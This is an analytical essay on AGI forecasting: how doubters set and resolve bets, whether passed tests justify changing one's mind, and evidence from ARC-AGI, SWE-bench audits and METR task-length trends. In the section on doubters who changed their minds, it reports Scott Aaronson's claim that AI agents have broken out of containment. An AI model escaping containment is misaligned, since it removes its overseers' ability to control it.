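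Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of such growth is 30% if AGI arrives by 2033 and 1% if it does not. Someone who initially gave AGI by 2033 a 50% chance should raise that to about 97% if the growth came, but lower it only to about 41% if it did not. The bet is therefore a good test of explosive growth, but its outcome would be strong evidence about AGI only if the growth came.

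### What makes criteria good

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine whether a prediction has come true. They are useful when they include a date, a judge, a threshold and a result that the doubter really thinks is unlikely.

| Case | Date | Judge | Threshold | Doubter thinks it unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Start of 2026 or 2030 | Published results, with outside help on the robot | Two of seven milestones | Not for 2030, in Barnett's case |
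| Marcus and Brundage | End of 2027 | An agreed panel | Eight of ten tasks | The odds don't say |
| Bouchard | None | None | None | Apparently, for most items |
| Moll | End of 2033 | Official statistics, or an arbiter | 15% growth in a year | Yes, under 20% |

Without a date, Bouchard's items can only succeed or remain open, so she can never say that AI has failed to meet them.

The threshold is harder to choose, because a precise test can measure the wrong thing. Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones were mostly exact, and even specified whether a model could use a calculator. But MATH turned out to be full of routine problems, which Barnett could have discovered beforehand by reading them, and faulty programs could pass the tests in APPS. "Nobel-calibre discovery" is closer to what people care about, but sensible judges could disagree about whether a theorem qualifies.

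One solution is to keep the vague words and name a judge. Taylor reports that in 2025 Michael Druggan agreed to a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematics by the end of 2030. The mathematician Daniel Litt will decide, based on his opinion on that day of what counts as "interesting". Besiroglu, this time betting on AI, made a more exact bet with Litt that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, for at most $100,000 each.

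Inviting experts to look for faults before the deadline also helps. Litt raised concerns about the proof-conversion task in the Marcus–Brundage bet. The task originally covered any proof in the literature, but published proofs rely on earlier results, so a system might have to convert hundreds of pages before it reached the proof in question. Under the revised test, a system has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas. The background for each paper is already in computer-checkable form or needs only a limited amount of extra reading.

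Criteria should also separate abilities that people might confuse. Planned Obsolescence's author had predicted that AI would not write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish. AI systems then proved theorems good enough for such a journal, but several people told her that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and concluded that AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". Separate forecasts about the proof and the writing would each have had a clear result.

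Her forecasts also showed how likely she thought each result was, which betting odds can hide. In each of five areas, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. If AI does most of the 20% tasks, she was too cautious, and if it fails at most of the 80% tasks, she was too optimistic. Marcus could add the same information to his bet by saying how likely he thinks AI is to do eight of the ten tasks.

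Bouchard uses weights out of five to show which evidence she thinks matters most, but she doesn't show how much any of it should change her view. To do that, she would have to say how likely each result is if AGI is near and how likely it is if AGI is far off.

Even Bouchard's example of a toddler or cat could be turned into a fair test. Researchers could leave a robot in a room of unfamiliar toys without telling it what to do, and record what it tried. They could then give it a task that only someone who had played with the toys would know how to do, such as using one toy to reach another, and compare its results with those of two-year-olds. Bouchard would have to approve the tasks and the pass mark before anyone brought in a robot, and estimate how likely a robot was to pass by a date such as 2030.

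## When a test is passed: changing the test or changing one's mind

Few doubters write down a test as carefully as Marcus did with Brundage. More often, a doubter says that machines cannot do a particular task, and years later a machine does it. If the doubter then decides that the task never required intelligence, critics complain that doubters define intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do.

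### The complaint

People usually trace the complaint to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported "Tesler's Theorem" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field. Once a technique works, people call it route planning or speech recognition instead of AI, which does no harm. Only Tesler's version implies that people change their idea of intelligence to exclude machines.

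Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "that's not thinking". Writers on AI came to call this the "AI effect". Santoro and Monin later used the same name for a change they found in how people rate human attributes.

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, applies the complaint to later cases. The author doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said you could play chess without being intelligent. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people said that chess is just a finite game with clear rules. When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they called it a parlour trick. The post also discusses a magazine writer's 2021 list of four things AI could not do: use common sense, learn continuously,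 understand cause and effect, and reason ethically. The common-sense example asked what a man ate if he ordered a steak in a restaurant and left a big tip. Schank's programs had answered much the same question about a hamburger in the 1970s. By 2024 GPT-4 got such questions mostly right and could handle simple cases of cause and effect. But the post's author did not expect even a machine that could do all four to convince the magazine writer.

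The list also contains evidence against the complaint. Doubters asked for continual learning in 2021 and were still asking for it in 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so they had not moved that goalpost. People who make the complaint also tend to treat critics as one person. If one critic said in 1974 that chess requires intelligence and another said in 1997 that it does not, neither has changed position. To show that someone moved a standard, we need that person's statements from before and after the test was passed.

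### What Dreyfus and Hofstadter wrote about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a forecast that turned out to be wrong by thirty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one. Critics often claim he said no computer would ever play good chess, but he was describing only the programs of the time. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to a new program, Mac Hack. AI researchers enjoyed this, but it showed only that programs had improved.

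Dreyfus did have a theory that chess could test. He argued that good players "zero in" on the promising part of the board, while programs can only "count out" possible moves, whose number grows exponentially. This suggested that counting out would never be enough to beat the best players. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, won largely by counting out. Dreyfus then said that brute force had worked because chess is a closed formal game, cut off from everyday life.

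Dreyfus drew that distinction 25 years before the defeat, so he did not invent it to explain the result away. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) separated formal activities, such as chess, from non-formal ones, such as understanding a conversation, and placed the deepest limits on machines in the second group. His general claim therefore survived Deep Blue's win, but his account of what winning at chess requires did not. LLMs are a harder case for the general claim because they converse well, although Dreyfus aimed his argument mainly at programs that follow explicit rules. He died in 2017, before LLMs raised this question.

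Hofstadter's prediction is also easy to misquote. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone, and the answer begins with "No". But Hofstadter added that there may be programs that can beat anyone, and that they will be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He therefore ruled out only a computer champion that could do nothing except play chess, such as Deep Blue.

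In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in a match it went on to lose. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that it did not, and compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. Hofstadter openly admitted his earlier belief, though his remark is often cited as a perfect example of redefinition. He also had a good reason to drop that belief. Anyone could confirm that Deep Blue had no other abilities, so superb chess plainly did not require general intelligence.

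He made other predictions that could turn out to be false. In the same list in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicts that no program will write beautiful music until it has emotions as complex as ours. In the 1990s David Cope's program EMI composed pieces in the style of Chopin. They deeply troubled Hofstadter because he found some of them good and the program plainly had no emotions.

### Two ways to give up a test

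A doubter who gives up a test after a machine passes it may be responding properly to evidence. To do so, the doubter has to find evidence, other than the machine's success, that the test was a poor measure. The doubter also has to make a new prediction that could fail, as Popper required, and someone who does neither has only withdrawn a prediction.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubter is 80% confident that a certain model cannot solve new kinds of problem. A model that can solve them would pass a test of this 90% of the time. A model that cannot would pass 5% of the time if the test is sound and 80% of the time if its answers have leaked into the training data. The doubter thinks there is a 10% chance of a leak, so the overall chance that an incapable model passes is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. The model passes. The doubter's confidence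 should fall to

(0.8 × 0.125) ÷ (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.36

Then somebody investigates the test.

| What the investigation finds | Confidence that the model cannot solve new kinds of problem |
|---|---|
| No investigation yet | 36% |
| The answers leaked | 78% |
| The answers did not leak | 18% |

The pass raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 29%, so the doubter is right to be more suspicious of the test than before. But suspicion alone leaves the doubter only 36% confident in the doubt. Getting back to nearly 80% takes evidence of a leak, and looking for it could instead lower the figure to 18%. Simply assuming a leak doesn't justify returning to nearly 80%, because an investigation might have found no leak.

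### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the series, has replaced the test twice.

| Version | What a system has to do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
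| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that combine or depend on context | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a game without instructions, work out the goal and reach it | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The early scores on the second and third versions come from the papers that introduced those versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

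ARC Prize had independent evidence against the first version. Its December 2024 technical report noted that the entries to a 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search through short programs. Many of the puzzles therefore required little reasoning. Chollet and his colleagues published this shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score, so o3's success did not lead them to the flaw.

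The second version seems to have fixed much of the problem. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a small search program, written by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, that uses no neural network. The program solved only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, taking about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. The comparison with the 49% is rough, because that figure combined many programs, but simple search clearly solves a smaller share of the tasks than it did on the first version.

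The third version was made for a different reason. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two measured "passive fluid intelligence", because they give the solver all the relevant information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3's games, a system has to find the information by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says this tests exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. People can solve all of the games.

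When o3 passed the first version, Chollet also made a new prediction, that it might score under 30% on the second, where a smart person would score over 95%. It scored 3%. Making a new prediction was the right kind of response, though this one was not very risky because Chollet was helping to build the test. The result showed that o3 still had a weakness, but not how hard it would be to fix. By December 2026, even competitors limited to modest hardware without internet access were scoring far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in this contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

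Chollet's view of the models changed too. In mid-2024 he held that LLMs mostly retrieve memorised patterns, and he cited their poor ARC scores as evidence. After o3 he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but that it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He explained its success as a search through possible solutions, guided by a neural network. He therefore kept his older belief that intelligence requires some form of program search, but gave up the belief that OpenAI's models did none.

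In the same article, Chollet said people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize formally defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, replacing a benchmark is a search for the remaining gaps and does not change what counts as AGI. The weakness is that the search has no deadline, so after any number of failures a test designer can still hope to find a task that machines can't do. The gaps have been closing faster, though. The benchmark's first version lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months, counting scores on the adapted setup. Case and Danger describe a fourth version, which will test open-ended innovation. Chollet could make his criterion much easier to apply by saying how long designers would have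 to fail to find such a task before he accepted that AGI had arrived.

People disagree about whether the adapted setup should count. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the score to the software around GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard setup keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize found that this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 98.4% at medium effort. But the software contained no information about the games, so the model still had to work out the rules and goals. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested.

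Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 while working offline, with an openly available model and a single graphics card. It had no training on the test games. It tried short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out, much as a careful human player might.

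A doubter can still say that the games are a small part of life. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users were already complaining about the model's faults the week it earned a perfect score. But doubters who used to cite low ARC scores as proof that machines cannot deal with anything unfamiliar need a reason to discount the high scores, and the evidence about this benchmark offers little support for one.

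### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified provides much more evidence against a test. The benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers had checked the problems for fairness. In the audit, engineers examined the 138 problems that o3 could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found that 35.5% had tests that required one particular way of writing the code, 18.8% had tests for features that the problem never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. These add up to the 59.4% that Landgrebe and Smith quote.

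The auditors looked only at problems that a strong model found difficult, where one would expect more faulty tests, so that figure does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. They found faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the full 500. If the other problems were sound, a programmer who solved everything correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best models already scored about 81%, so the test could show very little further improvement.

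Unfair tests make a model look worse than it is, but the audit also found leaked answers, which make it look better. A doubter who mentions only the leaks is using the audit selectively, and so is a believer who mentions only the unfair tests.

OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models had solved only about 23% of the tasks in 2025. A doubter could have predicted from that low score that models would stay weak on problems they had not memorised. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2, which would have counted against the prediction within months. Since OpenAI is not a doubter, its move shows that people on both sides discard tests that no longer measure what they want to know.

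### Whether believers have weakened the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the reverse complaint. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed stable for many years. They think some people have recently weakened it by equating AGI with good scores on many benchmarks or with the ability to do a large share of paid work. They connect the change to growing commercial incentives and see no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

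Their main example of the original standard is a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. Legg and Hutter put it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

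The formula supports part of the complaint, because it requires an agent to do well in an enormous variety of situations, and a high score on a few dozen benchmarks is a poor substitute for that. But it sets no threshold score for AGI, so no system could be shown to have met the definition or fallen short of it. The formula also measures only behaviour, even though Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who prefer it, go on to criticise behavioural definitions for ignoring how a system works.

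The history does not fit the complaint very well either. OpenAI adopted its economic definition in 2018, before it had a commercial language model, and the definition's standard of doing most economically valuable work better than people is not easy to meet. The complaint is fairer when applied to Huang and Brockman, who announced in September 2026, without defining the term, that AGI had arrived.

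Applying one written definition to old and new systems alike would remedy both complaints. Marcus helped write such a definition, the ten-ability scale he published with Hendrycks and others. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on it, a doubter could not fairly respond by adding an eleventh ability. It would also be unfair for a believer to claim that a system scoring 60% had reached human level.

### Doubters who changed their minds

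Hofstadter changed his mind considerably. In 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3, when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, had answered October 2016. He called the model "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He had always thought that machines could rival people in principle, but so far in the future that he didn't need to worry about it.

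His explanation shows that the result bore on a theory he held. Hofstadter had spent his career arguing that minds depend on loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself. In an LLM, signals pass through the network in one direction to produce each word. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a network, and that this showed he had been naive. He took the result as evidence against his view, though someone determined to protect the theory could have argued that an LLM does loop, since it reads the words it has already written before choosing the next.

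In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that about twenty years ago, sceptical academics like him said that AI would not take over the world without warning, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, so he has changed his view, and he says he is only keeping an old promise. He condemns what he calls a "neverending shell game", in which people respond to each success by falsely claiming that nobody ever denied it, and then name some other feat that would really convince them.

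Aaronson proposes testing one's honesty by imagining the recent news sent back twenty years and asking what one would have made of it then. This guards well against getting used to things, but it relies on people remembering their old opinions accurately, and he reports what many people used to say without a written record. The test also supports less than he concludes from it, because his younger self had agreed to panic, which is weaker than agreeing that an AI "Singularity" would have begun.

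Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, left a much better record. In an earlier interview for the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In the subtitle of his June 2025 essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", he called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". He observed that companies were paying to train their models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if they were close to a system that learns on the job as people do.

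Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. One of his two main reasons is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because it used AI so heavily. The other reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

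Patel then has to connect mathematics with AI research. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a new training recipe that works is valuable even if no one can explain why. On this view, the persistence and wide knowledge that have made AI so good at proofs would also be useful in AI research.

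In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he no longer assumes that progress must wait until researchers fix this. In Lakatos's terms, he kept the core and changed the protective belt, and so had to give up his forecast.

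The programmer Andrej Karpathy reversed himself faster but on a narrower question. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and expected it to take a decade to make them work, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Two months later he tried some new ones and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles in the meantime. The agents made fewer mistakes at each step, until it was quicker to hand them a task than to do it oneself. This counts against the view that useful agents had to wait for those obstacles to fall. It is weaker evidence about AGI, and Karpathy's remarks about programming gave no new date for it.

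### Doubters who moved less

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results as Patel and is still a "not soon" doubter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid feedback loop in AI research will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, puts that chance above 50%.

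Erdil has nevertheless changed his forecast. In 2025, he and Besiroglu gave Patel an interview whose opening section is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his estimate for AI that transforms the economy as 30 to 35 years or more. The year 2040 is 14 years away. These forecasts may not refer to exactly the same thing, but if they are close in meaning, he has roughly halved his estimate in under two years.

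Erdil and Patel mainly disagree about a step between the evidence and the conclusion. Suppose AI research had only a fixed amount of computing power and data. Better AI could find ways to use these resources more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Erdil doubts that anyone has enough evidence to be confident that this loop would run for long. He sees a proof of a famous theorem as little evidence that it would, so he can accept that AI has become brilliant at mathematics without changing his mind as much as Patel.

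Marcus's conclusions have changed least. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and said the key question was how robust the model's new abilities were. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own.

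That finding supports Marcus's claim that symbols help in solving new problems, but not his claim that engineers have to build symbolic machinery into a system. Astra may have learned to invent its notation through ordinary training, in which case the finding counts against the "wrong method" doubt. Marcus acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system works, so he was too quick to claim vindication.

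Marcus was more cautious about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might just exploit the fact that a computer can check proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He treated this as an empirical question, listing what he would need to know to decide, including how often the system failed and how OpenAI had trained it.

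In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue's victory, a triumph in one specialized field. The proof depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. No such library exists for medicine or business. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

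One of his arguments is weak. He says that if AGI had arrived, a human mathematician would not have had to guide the process. But no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either, so a machine could do almost everything that people do and still need help with it.

His 2024 prediction is a better reason for not changing his mind, and it is partly right. He expected AI to do better in mathematics than elsewhere, so seeing this happen should not change his view. But he predicted where progress would be fastest, not how far it would go. If he did not expect AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years, the size of the success was still a surprise, and it is some evidence that he was too pessimistic about the models.

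Marcus now also relies heavily on economic arguments. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) he argues that training costs are enormous, that competition keeps prices low and that unreliable models bring customers little return. He has made this argument since 2023, so he did not retreat to it when the mathematics went against him. But it is a separate claim, since a company could build an AGI and still lose money on it. In December he told a technology summit in Dubai that nobody will reach AGI in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. That forecast has a date and would be a proper prediction if it also had an agreed test.

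### When a doubter ought to move

A change of mind is better evidence that the doubt was empirical when the person can say which belief the new result contradicted, as Hofstadter did about networks without loops and Patel did about learning on the job. The change alone does not show this, because the person may be following the crowd. Wiblin notes that opinion about AI has swung up and down since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology.

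When a doubter doesn't change their mind after a test is passed, outsiders find it even harder to interpret, because the doubter may have expected the result. For example, Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true, the press will probably report them as a defeat for the doubters. But Erdil will have no reason to shorten his forecast, because he already included them in it.

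Probability theory does impose one constraint on every doubter. Let D be the doubt, and suppose that a machine will either fail a test (F) or succeed (S). Then

P(D) = P(F) × P(D given F) + P(S) × P(D given S)

Today's confidence has to equal the average of the confidence one would have after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. If failure would raise the doubter's confidence, success has to lower it. Suppose a doubter is 80% confident, thinks the machine has a 90% chance of failing, and would rise to 82% if it did. Then success has to bring the doubter down to

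(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.82) ÷ 0.1 = 0.62

A doubter who expects machines to fail should become only slightly more confident after each failure, but much less confident after a success. This is why someone can look reasonable for years, growing slightly more confident each time a chatbot blunders, and then seem stubborn when they barely react to a machine doing something remarkable.

With this rule, we can check a doubter without guessing at motives. We find cases where the doubter cited machines' failure at a task as support, then see what the doubter said when machines succeeded at it. Chollet passes this check because he had cited low ARC scores as evidence that the models could not adapt to new tasks, and he changed his view of them when o3 scored well.

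In September, Marcus remarked that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and he treated this as a point in his favour. AI can probably already do one of them, converting published proofs into computer-checkable form. In November, he cited the usefulness of proof-checking software as a reason to think that the Riemann result would not generalise. If the judges decide that AI has met the proof-conversion task, Marcus can fairly say that it is the one he found least surprising. But he can't dismiss the success as irrelevant, because he had treated the lack of success as support for his position.

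## Whether belief in human-level AI is empirical

Most believers in AGI argue from physics that it is possible and from trends that it will come fairly soon, and evidence can bear on both arguments. The bare claim that some machine will someday be an AGI is unfalsifiable, which gives some support to doubters who reply that believers take AGI on faith.

### Possibility in principle

The argument from physics is that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Its most exact version uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. This claim is about procedures and implies nothing about physical objects such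 as brains. The physicist David Deutsch later extended it to nature, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, which means roughly any system of limited size. Ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the physicalist argument in order to reject it. With two steps that they leave implicit, it runs:

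1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the present state of an isolated system into its state after a time t. H describes the energies and forces in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. A universal computer can simulate any such system as precisely as we like.
4. So a computer could simulate a brain.
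5. A computer that simulates a brain can do the cognitive tasks that the brain does.
6. So a computer could be an AGI.

The first step is mostly biology but also includes the philosophical claim that nothing non-physical contributes to thought. The second is physics. A real brain is never isolated, since it exchanges heat, blood and information with its surroundings, but a simulation could include some of those surroundings.

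Landgrebe and Smith point out that the third step, Deutsch's principle, is a conjecture about physics. It is hard to test. No list of measurements could refute it directly, since for any finite list of numbers there is a program that prints it. Physicists would have to find a well-confirmed theory whose predictions no computer could work out, and show that the brain depends on it. Penrose expects something like this, so on this point doubters like him and believers in human-level AI disagree about physics.

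AI companies use ordinary computers, which can approximate a quantum system, but in general the work roughly doubles with every particle added, so simulating a whole brain particle by particle is infeasible. Believers in human-level AI usually assume that a much coarser description, in terms of neurons and their chemistry, would be enough. Neuroscientists can test that assumption, and the argument applies to the machines people build only if it is true.

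Philosophy matters most at the fifth step. Searle objected that a simulated brain need not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. This objection doesn't rule out AGI, because AGI is defined by the tasks it can perform, and a correct proof printed by a simulated mathematician is still a real proof.

Landgrebe and Smith's main reply is that a computer could simulate the brain only if somebody gave it H and the brain's starting state, which they think nobody can ever obtain. They do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are "uncomputable once known". This concedes most of what the physicalist wanted, because the obstacle is then what people can find out rather than what computers can do. The physicalist, in turn, has to concede that their argument does not show that anyone will build an AGI, or when. The argument was as strong when Deutsch published his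 principle as it is now, so it cannot be a reason to expect AGI soon.

### Schubert's case from trends

Believers use trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Stefan Schubert argues in his post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (May 2026) that the evidence now favours believers even by a cautious person's standards. He thinks people had a point when they used to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI as armchair speculation. AI has no natural measure of progress comparable to temperature for the climate. Ajeya Cotra's well-known "Bio Anchors" report (2020) tried to supply one by comparing the computing power used to train AI with estimates of the brain's. It gave a median date of about 2052 for AI that transforms the world, but the date moved by decades depending on whether one compared training to a human lifetime or to the whole of evolution.

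Schubert thinks two newer trends require fewer assumptions. One is the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. The other is how much customers pay AI companies, which rises every year, and he doubts that people who use AI daily are wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and he says that those who predict this "have the burden of proof". He does not rule out long timelines, which he says new technical obstacles or political intervention could cause.

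### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's researchers introduced their measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "50% time horizon", the value of t at which the model should succeed half the time.

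The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Together these imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail a fifth of 25-minute ones.

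The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They have grown faster since the paper came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's post from early 2026, gives the figures for two Claude Opus models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that put the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

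| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, which is 20 months at the fast rate and over three years at the slow one.

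METR attaches several warnings to these numbers. The human times are for people new to the task, such as a freelancer, so someone who already knows the project would be faster. METR (2026) disclosed in January that people had done only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the times for the others were estimates. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added longer tasks.

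### Whether the graph justifies no update

Bouchard, the doubter who had listed six kinds of evidence, replied to Schubert in the comments. Among other critics she cited Nathan Witkin, who had told a reader that "the proper update is zero". Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes four main complaints about the original study:

- **Tidy tasks.** A computer could score every task automatically. On the messier half of the tasks, no model then tested succeeded more than 30% of the time.
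- **Leaked answers.** Most of the longer tasks came from a set called HCAST. Witkin traced 35 groups of these tasks and found that 11 had published solutions and another 10 were public without solutions.
- **Few people.** About three people timed each HCAST task. METR found them mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed.
- **Slow people.** On some problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

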